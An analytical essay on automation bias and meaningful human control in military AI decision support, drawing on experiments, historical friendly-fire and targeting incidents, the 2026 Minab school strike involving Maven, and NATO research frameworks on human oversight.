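Advice can also influence people on questions that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre, 41 with a humanoid robot and 21 with a person. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war, ranging from the deaths of all the soldiers (about 6 million) to the deaths of all the civilians (about 4 million).

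The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. It then recommended the option with the fewest civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 ended up with their original choice.

After receiving advice, 49% of the cadets with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their choice. The human group had only 21 cadets, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, there is no sign that the robot had less influence, even though several cadets with the robot said they distrusted it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The experiment cannot show automation bias, because nobody can say which choice was right and no group reconsidered without advice. It does suggest that a recommendation can change which deaths an officer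 accepts even when it contains no new facts.

### What officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are further into their careers than cadets and from whom the United States will draw its generals and admirals. The survey, run in October 2023, was a conjoint experiment, which combines features at random in each scenario to estimate the effect of each one. Officers read about a US Army that had a new AI technology in a large war, and rated their trust in the technology. The scenarios varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy and regulation, and the number of civilians it killed.

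The number of civilian deaths affected trust most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest death toll lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that kept some human control. Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no clear difference.

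The officers in Lushenko's study rated a technology used in a war and its results, though Lushenko presents their ratings as evidence about AI in strategic decisions. They did not receive advice, and the study did not measure whether they could spot bad advice. Such ratings may reveal little about behaviour, as the case of the cadets who distrusted a robot's morals shows.

One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. The launcher detector described earlier could meet that standard because it classifies 98% of vehicles correctly, even though two in three of its flags are wrong.

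Lushenko cites a study by Miron and colleagues, who found that senior British officers weigh largely the same factors. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys from 2023 and 2025 that asked students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course whether military AI is acceptable. These surveys help predict whether officers will welcome a new system, but not whether they will notice when it is wrong.

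### Tests in European armed forces

The most useful European experiment comes from Germany. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) asked 29 active-duty soldiers to brief a military leader on the 2017 sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. The soldiers received 50 news articles that mentioned Syria and poison gas, many of them distractions. Fourteen soldiers had a tool that answered questions, summarised texts and highlighted names and places, while the other fifteen had an ordinary keyword search. Both groups had 25 minutes to answer questions and five more to judge how likely various statements were.

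Seven experienced analysts had done the same work with no time limit, taking almost four hours on average, and their answers served as the benchmark. The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, and those without it scored 11.5. The AI group's probability estimates were also closer to the experts', yet these soldiers felt no more confident than the others. This is encouraging because AI made civilians more confident in the film experiment described earlier.

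The tool helped most with short factual questions, such as how many people had been hurt. It gave no clear advantage when the answer required an argument or the sources conflicted. A commander deciding whether forty vehicles are part of an exercise or an attack faces that harder kind of question.

Two of the questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, and the correct answer was none. The AI search answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. The number of soldiers who copied these false answers would have been a measure of automation bias, but Nitzl and colleagues do not report it. The higher overall score could hide such mistakes, as it did in the 1999 flight simulator.

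No published experiment seems to have tested over-reliance on AI among NATO headquarters staff, with MSS NATO or any other system. The Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025) describes the closest equivalent, a June 2025 trial at Kjevik, Norway. Norwegian master's students in military studies played headquarters staff in a three-week exercise. One team followed NATO's planning method without AI, another followed it with AI, and a third used AI with a different method, based on design thinking.

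The team that combined NATO's method with AI used the tool continuously and reported deeper insight into the problem and less mental strain. The design team used it less because the tool did not suit its way of working. Only one team used each method, so any difference between the teams could come from the people in them. The Swedish Defence University published no scores, and its account omits how often the AI was wrong and whether the planners noticed.

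## Over-trust and distrust in real operations, 1988 to 2026

Over-trust explains a disaster involving a computer only if the computer was wrong or silent, people relied on it, and they had the time and information to do better. The American shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, one of the best-known cases, does not fit this description because the computer was right.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

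On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew thought the plane was an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the results to the crew. Its recordings, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty had when he led the official investigation, show that the airliner was climbing throughout and had reached about 12,000 feet at the time of the launch. They also show that it answered the ship's electronic identification request with a civilian code. Meanwhile, crew members in the operations room were calling out that it was descending and gaining speed.

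One operator had also reported a military code. According to Fogarty, the operator had left his equipment set to the airport for about 90 seconds after the airliner flew on, picked up the reply of a military aircraft there, and matched it to the airliner. Once the crew had heard "F-14", some of them unconsciously interpreted later information to fit that identification. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment", and it is a form of confirmation bias.

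Nobody compared the altitude from Aegis with their own judgement and rejected it, so this was not algorithm aversion either. The correct figure never reached Captain Will Rogers, who had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat.

The design of Aegis did make the mistake easier. It showed altitude as a number on a small screen, so operators had to remember the previous number to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Fisher and Kingma (2001), in *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters*, describe how Aegis first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then gave it a new number and reused 4474 for a distant warplane. Anyone who then asked what 4474 was doing could have received accurate data about the warplane instead of the airliner.

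O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that investigators blamed overwhelmed people on a ship with little or no AI. Flight 655 would probably have landed safely if the ship's crew had trusted their computers, although the case is sometimes used as a warning against trusting computers.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air and missile defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the board of inquiry findings that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot had wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were very broad because they had to cover many types of missile from around the world.

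The battery's crew saw a symbol heading straight for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic identification request and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed without the aircrew noticing.

The crew could check very little because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could not see the wider air picture and could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change, but waiting would have been hard when they thought a missile was about to hit them.

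The crew had one reason for doubt that needed no equipment, since anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft and Iraq's air force was not flying. However, the board found that their training had covered generic threats, not Iraq's weapons or false alarms. It had also taught them to trust the system.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. The officer was on the loop but did not realise what the system would do next, so the incident is weak evidence of how people handle advice. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot received a cockpit warning of a hostile radar, fired at it and hit a Patriot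 radar.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles during the invasion of Iraq, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile alarms would be wrong. The Army had set up the Patriot for heavy missile attacks, in which there would be far more real missiles and trusting the alarms would make more sense.

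The crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias, because they relied on the software more than its reliability justified. But the Army had trained them to rely on it and sent them into the field without their radios, and they had only a minute to decide. A course on resisting automation bias would have fixed the smallest part of the problem. The Defense Science Board called for changes to the software, displays and training to give operators more control.

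### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a program the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

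The army disputed this. It said that it had no AI system for identifying terrorists, that the software only helped analysts cross-check intelligence, and that analysts had to examine every target independently.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Checking the person's sex catches a mistake only when the program has marked a woman, so if nearly all the people it wrongly marked were men, the review caught almost none of its mistakes.

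Whether this was automation bias depends on whose account is right. Abraham's sources said that commanders had approved the use of the lists without requiring anyone to check why the program had picked a name. If so, the officers were following procedure, which is not automation bias. If the rules required an independent examination, an officer who spent 20 seconds was breaking them, and automation bias is a plausible reason. Data on the time between opening and approving each file would do much to settle the question, but the army has not published any.

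### The Minab school, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The US strike was not a NATO operation.

The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article in Crust News, which is openly hostile to the Trump administration. The dead were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Iranian state media had earlier reported 168 children and 14 adults. Many accounts say the school was for girls, but 73 of the pupils in the prosecutor's count were boys.

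A UN fact-finding mission on Iran also put the toll at 156 or more (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab*, 2026). In September 2026 the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the US had acted "wilfully" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026), by which it meant that the US had recklessly chosen the building as a target while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The mission did not have to show that anyone knew it was a school. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

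### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. At some point between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base. The school got three public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls, according to Just Security, an online forum on law and national security. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), an account of Bloomberg's investigation.

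US Central Command took its coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the building as part of the base. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people who planned the strike never saw the analyst's remarks. The agency oversees two intelligence databases, MIDB and MARS, and the switch between them is behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

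Analysts did not manage to update every record before the war. They started with mobile and more dangerous targets, according to a CNN report summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). This order is reasonable when time is short, because missile launchers move, but records of buildings can also go out of date, for example when a barracks becomes a school at the same coordinates.

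Staff then entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Torpey reports that the software cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team in the Pentagon reviewed the site before the launch.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If the one remaining specialist had spent ten minutes on each, the job would have taken about 167 hours, or nearly a week of continuous work. Ten specialists could have done it in under 17 hours.

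A quick look at a public map might have been enough. At a minute per site, one person could check 1,000 sites in about 17 hours, and ten people could do it in less than two. The rush explains why nobody studied the site closely, but it is a poor excuse for not checking a map.

### Did staff expect Maven to warn them?

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blamed bad intelligence, old satellite imagery and over-reliance on Maven. The officials said some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

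If the officials are right, this was an error of omission. The users may have assumed that a program that had processed everything would have flagged an error, without ever deciding to trust the label "military".

Palantir told Bloomberg that the data in the system, and the job of spotting gaps in the intelligence, were not its responsibility. It added that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. This may well be true, but it does not rule out automation bias, because people can over-rely on a program that works as intended by expecting it to do a job it was not built for. After the strike, Palantir added functions that look for such inconsistencies.

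Earlier sources had blamed people, not AI. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably a common human one and unlikely to be the result of new technology. Former military officials and others told Semafor much the same, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). They said analysts had missed subtle but important changes in satellite images.

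Those sources spoke within three weeks of the strike, and the investigating officer reportedly did not submit a first version of the report until April, so Bloomberg's sources had more information. Everyone involved also has an interest in the answer, since officials may prefer to share the blame with a contractor and the contractor would prefer to avoid it.

The two explanations are also less opposed than they appear in the headlines, because over-reliance on software is a human error. The March sources were mainly denying that an algorithm had picked out a school by itself, and no later report contradicts them. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point, and adds that Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said humans made the final decisions on what to attack.

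### The warnings that commanders set aside

CNN's reporting from July is harder to explain as automation bias, because it describes commanders relying too little on automatic warnings. Its sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts prompting users to re-verify old information. According to Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. One source told CNN that "it was obviously old info".

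Both accounts could be true of different people. The published reports do not make clear whether the platform with the alerts was Maven or a separate system that supplied it. If it was separate and the alerts did not carry over, a commander could have approved the old records knowing about the alerts, while a planner working in Maven saw a ranked list without them and assumed it had been checked. Only the planner's mistake would then be automation bias.

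The alerts may also have been nearly useless for identifying the school. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Suppose 800 of 1,000 targets carried an alert and five of those were no longer military. An officer who re-verified alerted targets at random would find one mistake in every 160 checks. People quickly learn to click past a warning like that. The alerts would have worked better if they had separated records that were merely old from those where something had visibly changed, a distinction the analyst's 2019 note could have provided.

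Recklessness means knowing about a risk and going ahead anyway, whereas someone with automation bias typically does not notice the risk. If the UN mission is right that the people who approved the strike were reckless, their decision was not a case of automation bias. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the US had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it adequately. The accounts of Bloomberg's and CNN's reporting do not mention this intelligence, which would give planners a reason unrelated to Maven's ranking to choose the site.

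### Would it have happened without AI?

A similar mistake happened without AI in May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had proposed the target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have caught the mistake did not have the embassy's new address. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that one intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target, but these did not stop the strike.

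So a wrong record and a lost warning are enough to cause such a strike, and both occurred at Minab. Software could still have made the strike more likely by letting a headquarters use many more old records in one day. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. If AI simply copies current military tasks, he said, "it can speed up that type of error". O'Connor reports that 13,000 targets had been struck after a month. If one in a hundred of them had a wrong record, 130 targets would have been wrong.

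On the evidence so far, automation bias probably contributed at Minab but was not the main cause. The record was wrong before Maven processed it, and commanders reportedly chose not to have old records checked. The only public evidence of automation bias is what anonymous officials told one news organisation.

The Pentagon's report could change this assessment. Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold it until after the midterm elections of 3 November, although it had been nearly complete for months. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. To settle the question, the report would need to include what the planners saw on their screens, such as the record's date and any alert, and how long they spent reviewing the site. The number of other old records they sent back for checking would also help.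 If they regularly caught stale records before they had Maven and stopped afterwards, that would be strong evidence of automation bias.

The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered that review for Minab, according to Cohen's sources, and only a handful of officers could see what investigators had learned from interviews. A US official replied that the Pentagon's investigation was meant to replace the review. Either way, officers were still choosing targets in Iran without knowing what had gone wrong at Minab.

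According to Torpey, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship in the same region because a special operations analyst's language model had wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. This looks more like a plain error of commission than Minab does, because the model generated the false claim, whereas people had entered the false label at Minab years before.

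### What Minab means for NATO's system

MSS NATO belongs to the same product family as the software Central Command used, but what happened at Minab does not show that MSS NATO would recommend a school as a target. NATO's version may have different functions, and its staff use different data under different rules. Central Command was also starting a war at a pace no NATO headquarters has attempted with this system.

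Minab is still relevant because an officer at SHAPE or Brunssum also sees the result of many records on one map and may make the same false assumption that the software has compared them. In the Baltic case, an old readiness record put the wrong brigade at the top of the list in much the same way.

Palantir's reply also has a practical consequence for NATO, because if the company is not responsible for finding faults in the data, NATO or the nation that supplied the record must find them. The officer using the system needs to know which of them checked the record, and when. NATO does not seem to have said publicly whether its version flags stale records, or whether it has received the functions that Palantir built after the strike.

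## Human in the loop and meaningful human control

Suppose an officer on the night shift at Brunssum approves targets. Her screen shows one recommendation at a time, with the target's type, its position and the artillery battery that could hit it. She can press "approve" or "reject". Sixty recommendations arrive every hour. She cannot open the picture, radar track or database record behind any of them, and in three months she has never seen anyone reject one.

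This arrangement has a human in the loop, because no battery fires until she approves. But she approves all 480 recommendations she receives in an eight-hour shift, and if 95% of them are right, about 24 are wrong.

The lack of rejections should worry the officer's commander. If the software were right 95% of the time and officers caught at least half of its errors, the chance of a shift with 480 recommendations and no rejections would be at most 0.975 to the power of 480, or about one in 190,000. So either the software is right far more than 95% of the time or the officers are not really checking it, and the officer at the screen cannot tell which.

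### Six conditions for control

In 2019 Boardman and Butcher described six conditions for human control that a NATO exploratory team had developed. These conditions are matters of degree, as Boardman and McNeish stress in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, and the night officer meets each of them only slightly.

| Condition | Meaning | What the night officer has |
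|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | She can choose from all the possible courses of action | Two buttons, and no way to wait, ask for a new picture or suggest another unit |
| Power to affect the system | She can change its behaviour, at the time or beforehand | She can stop one strike, but the detector will flag the same crane lorry tomorrow |
| Time | She can take in the information, decide and act | 60 seconds, if she never takes a break |
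| Understanding of the situation | She knows enough about events to make an informed choice | One line of text |
| Understanding of the system | She knows where its information comes from, how good it is and why it recommends this | No sources, dates or error rates |
| Ability to predict its behaviour | She knows how it will behave in different circumstances | She has never seen anyone catch a mistake, so she doesn't know that snow confuses it |

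Diplomats and experts at the UN talks on autonomous weapons use the term "nominal human control" for cases where a person is there mainly to satisfy a policy, or to serve as what the researcher M. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a night officer whose name is in the log takes the blame for a wrongful strike, which protects whoever designed her job.

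van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, compare this with a self-driving car that suddenly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver. If the driver crashes, people will say he was at the wheel, but the designers never gave him enough time or information to be in control.

### Changing one condition at a time

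Giving an officer ten minutes to review each recommendation would not give her more information if the screen still showed only one line of text. She could call the intelligence cell, but she would then be using the extra time to get information that the screen left out.

If the officer instead sees a sharp picture, still at one recommendation a minute, she can recognise the crane lorry. Showing her the picture is probably the most useful single change, but it wouldn't protect her from old information. A 2012 satellite picture of the Minab school would have shown a building inside a military base, and an officer who saw it without a date would have had no reason to object.

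Knowing more about the system can help even without a picture. Suppose she learns that only 30% of the detector's flags from foggy areas are right, and the screen shows which flags come from those areas. If she rejects them all, she will be right about 70% of them, compared with 30% if she accepts them all. But she will also dismiss every real launcher flagged in the fog, because she can't tell which flags are correct.

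Training might teach an operator to predict the detector's mistakes. She could work through 200 old cases with the answers attached and learn that it confuses cranes with launchers. But she could do little with this knowledge at her usual screen, because it gives her only a line of text, which doesn't show whether the "launcher" has a crane's hook.

More freedom to reject recommendations could reduce accuracy. Suppose a commander promises a subordinate that nobody will blame her for rejecting a recommendation. She still has no reason to reject one rather than another. If she rejects one in ten at random, the formula for a human check gives an accuracy of 86%, down from 95%.

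The operator should also be able to change what the software does, for example by barring it from recommending any target within 500 metres of a school. This rule takes none of her 60 seconds of review time and works just as well at 600 recommendations an hour. But it depends on a correct list of schools, and a list drawn from the database behind the Minab strike would have left out the school that was hit.

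Boardman and McNeish give no rule for combining the six conditions, and simply adding them up would be misleading, because a gap in one can cancel an improvement in another. For example, officers gain little from more time if they can't see a recommendation's sources, or from training if they lack a picture of the situation. The changes also require more staff. If each recommendation takes ten minutes to check properly, the headquarters needs ten officers to handle sixty an hour, or must accept six an hour with one officer.

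The joint force commander with the ranked list of brigades is in the loop in the same sense as the night officer, but she has twenty minutes, a telephone and the authority to ask for something else. Her control is weakest in freedom of choice, because the list omits the option of blocking the bridge.

### Where the term came from

According to Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2026), Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the term "meaningful human control" when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. Article 36 published the idea in 2013. Moyes wanted human control over individual attacks, so a government's general decision to use force would not be enough.

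Article 36 said little about what meaningful human control involved. The vagueness was useful at first, because states discussing autonomous weapons at the UN had trouble agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" that let the talks continue without settling the question. In 2015, more than 3,000 AI experts signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

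By 2025 the UN's expert group had replaced the term "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood thinks some states probably found the older term too politicised, but argues that the idea behind it has survived. Researchers on driverless cars and medical AI have also adopted the idea.

Software that only advises easily meets the original demand because a person approves every attack, even if the night officer gives that approval sixty times an hour. This is a good reason to ask more of the term, as several researchers do. *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024), a chapter on the legal side, argues that the concept has to cover military AI in general, not just autonomous weapons. At an expert session of the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, participants discussed how decision support systems can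 erode human control. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a program that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile, but whose label may lead someone further down the chain to fire.

### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain what makes control meaningful. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. Someone who knocks over a vase during a seizure isn't responsible, because no reason could have stopped the movement.

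Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control of a machine. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted moral responsibility for its effects.

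One way to check for tracking is to change a reason and see whether the output changes. The commander at Brunssum wants to stop the column without leaving a gap elsewhere on the border. If a gap becomes much more dangerous, the ranking of brigades stays the same because the formula does not include gaps. On this point the software does not track her reasons, and spending longer on the list would not change that.

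The Minab strike fails the same check. Everyone involved would presumably have agreed that a school is a reason not to strike, but the target record stayed the same after the building became a school.

Tracing is harder to judge in this case. The analyst who noticed changes in 2019 knew something about the building but did not choose the target. A planner who thought Maven had checked the record did not understand the system. If CNN's sources are right that senior commanders knowingly bypassed the alerts about old information, an investigator could trace much of the outcome to them. The strike would then have at least partly met the tracing condition while completely failing the tracking condition.

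Neither condition requires a person to press a button at the last moment, so software that nobody supervises in real time could meet both. A system with a human in the loop could still fail both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account therefore fits decision support better than the slogan about individual attacks does.

Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict. In Wood's example, a smart thermostat measures how warm its owner feels and adjusts the office temperature to suit him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting, and the cold could make him ill. The thermostat does not track this moral reason, but Wood says it is still under the control of its owner, who forgot about his colleague.

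The example is convincing because the owner knows what his thermostat does. A commander who knows that the formula ignores gaps but forgets to allow for this is in the same position and has used her control badly. If nobody told her that the formula ignores gaps, she didn't have that control. The objection is fair against a strict reading of tracking, but it makes the conditions about understanding and predicting the system more important.

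### What NATO's research group found

After the exploratory team, NATO set up a research task group, HFM-330, named after its Human Factors and Medicine panel. The group included researchers from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Sweden and Australia. Under its working description, people have control when they can make "informed choices in sufficient time" to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. The undesired effect may come later, so an officer who approves a harmless step without knowing what it will lead to does not have control.

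The group's final report, NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, sorts control by when people exercise it, who exercises it and what they act on. The report is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

The timing of human control matters because people rarely have plenty of time and good information at once. With real-time control, a person acts as the problem arises, so she can have the latest information but may not have time to think about it. With prior control, she decides beforehand, when she can think and take advice but has to guess at the circumstances. As van Diggelen and colleagues put it, the best solution is usually to settle moral questions as early as possible and leave room for last-minute adjustments.

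Suppose that at noon, when things are quiet, the commander orders that the software must send back any target whose record is more than 30 days old. If that removes 40 of the 60 recommendations an hour, the night officer has three minutes for each of the other 20 instead of one. But the commander cannot know at noon that a family will take shelter in a barracks at midnight, so somebody still has to be able to stop that strike.

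The **by whom** question is whether one person or many exercise control. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that lists 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack. They compare the stages to an iceberg because only the last few are visible. The night officer works near the end of this sequence, but the engineer who set the detector's threshold and the commander who made the 30-day rule also controlled what reached her screen.

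People can exercise control directly, by acting on the system itself, or indirectly, by acting on something around it. In the brigade case, direct control could mean changing the ranking, and indirect control could mean deciding that staff may use the ranking for fuel deliveries but not near a tense border.

The report also lists 17 possible methods for keeping control. They range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for organisations, according to a summary by Nordic Defence Sector. The group sensibly concludes that no single solution works everywhere, but this leaves a headquarters to choose among the 17.

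Boardman and McNeish, drawing on the group's work, describe the stages of a system's life at which people can act. The night officer herself could have taken almost none of the steps that might have helped, and much of her problem could have been found before her first shift. The people who wrote the requirements could have insisted on a link to the source. Testers could have checked whether anyone can review a target in 60 seconds, and planners could have put more officers on the shift. Afterwards, a debrief could have revealed three months without a rejection.

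### The bowtie model

The group's "holistic bowtie model" maps who and what affects control at each level. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, several of whom also worked on HFM-330, describe it in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (2024). The model puts meaningful human control at the centre and from there links the person and the machine to larger systems, organisations and society.

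In the invented case, the individual is an officer who may be tired by four in the morning, and the system is a screen that does not show sources. The organisation is a headquarters that has given one person the work of ten. Society acts through the governments that decide what they will accept in their name and how many officers they will pay for. An ergonomics expert who looked only at the screen might add a bigger picture of each target but keep the rate at sixty an hour.

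Flemisch and colleagues use two dogs to distinguish effective control from meaningful control. A drug dealer may have perfect command of his attack dog, but hardly anyone would call that control meaningful. The handler of a well-trained police dog also has effective control, and is accountable to the law. Similarly, a headquarters could get exactly the strikes it ordered even when those orders were wrong.

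The larger levels matter because control over each part does not guarantee control over the whole. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs helped cause a sudden stock market crash by trading too fast and in too great numbers for people to manage. Boardman and McNeish expect similar trouble when several military AI systems interact. For example, one tool might recommend sending a brigade to the river while another recommends sending its fuel trucks south. Each recommendation could be sensible on its own, but if two officers each approved one, the brigade would reach the river with no fuel.

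The model is a good reminder of where to look, but it gives little guidance on what to do. GovConExec reports that it extends to systems as large as Earth and space, which is too broad a scale for working out how many officers a commander needs at night. The model also names four levels without establishing how much control at one level can make up for too little at another.

### Is it too vague to test?

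Many researchers who like the concept of meaningful human control complain that nobody can test for it. The chapter on legal aspects calls it relatively indeterminate, and *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2024) finds it still unclear how to turn the concept into requirements that engineers can verify. A NATO symposium on human control in information warfare also called for robust ways to measure it. Without a test that could show that the night officer lacks meaningful control, a supplier can claim that she has it.

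*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) divides the concept into five parts: awareness, weaponeering (matching a weapon to its target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. HFM-330 went further and drafted example requirements for each of the six conditions. One is that a system must give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand the situation and the system, predict what the system will do, decide and act. The group put such phrases in brackets, and each project has to replace them with something measurable.

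"Sufficient time" is about as vague as "meaningful" until somebody fills in the brackets, which is possible. A headquarters could require that trained officers find at least 80% of the wrong recommendations hidden among real ones. If a trial found that they caught 10% at sixty recommendations an hour, 55% at twenty and 85% at six, the night shift would fail the requirement at sixty and at twenty. Its commander would then know roughly how much the shift would have to slow down to pass.

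Freedom of choice is harder to measure than time, because nobody can count the options that a list leaves out. Trials also cannot establish whether 80% is enough, because that depends on how bad a wrongful strike is compared with a missed one. People have to make that judgement for any dangerous machine. It is fair to call the phrase "meaningful human control" vague on its own, but that criticism is much weaker when a requirement includes a number.

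### Can control beforehand be enough?

Wood argues against the idea that somebody must watch or approve at the moment of action, because this requirement would in effect ban any weapon that works without supervision. Wood argues that the people who deploy such a weapon can control it by limiting what it may attack and how they use it, and by tying each deployment to a particular human decision. Within those limits, the weapon carries out what they have already decided. Wood calls such systems "will-extending" and concludes that their users keep both control and responsibility, even if they cannot call the weapon back.

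Van Diggelen and colleagues see a gradual change from weapons carrying out a decision to weapons making one, with no sharp line between them. They note that few people would say a guided torpedo makes a moral decision when it hits the ship its crew chose. A naval mine that waits for the sound of a certain kind of ship is a less clear case, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is less clear still.

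Boardman and McNeish accept that prior control is sometimes the only kind available, for example when an enemy jams the radio or a missile leaves no time to react. Prior control also requires people to think through the moral and legal complications in advance. They cite Umbrello, who considers control over a system's design stricter than control during its use. An operator who can intervene may not understand why the system behaves as it does.

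The weak point is the time between the decision and its effect. Suppose a commander decides at noon that her forces may strike launchers in a certain forest until six the next morning. At four, villagers flee into the forest in lorries that the detector could mistake for launchers. Her limits were reasonable when she set them, but such surprises are much more likely over eighteen hours than during a torpedo's ten-minute run. Wood also assumes that the people who deploy a system act in good faith, so his argument offers no protection against a headquarters that deliberately sets careless limits.

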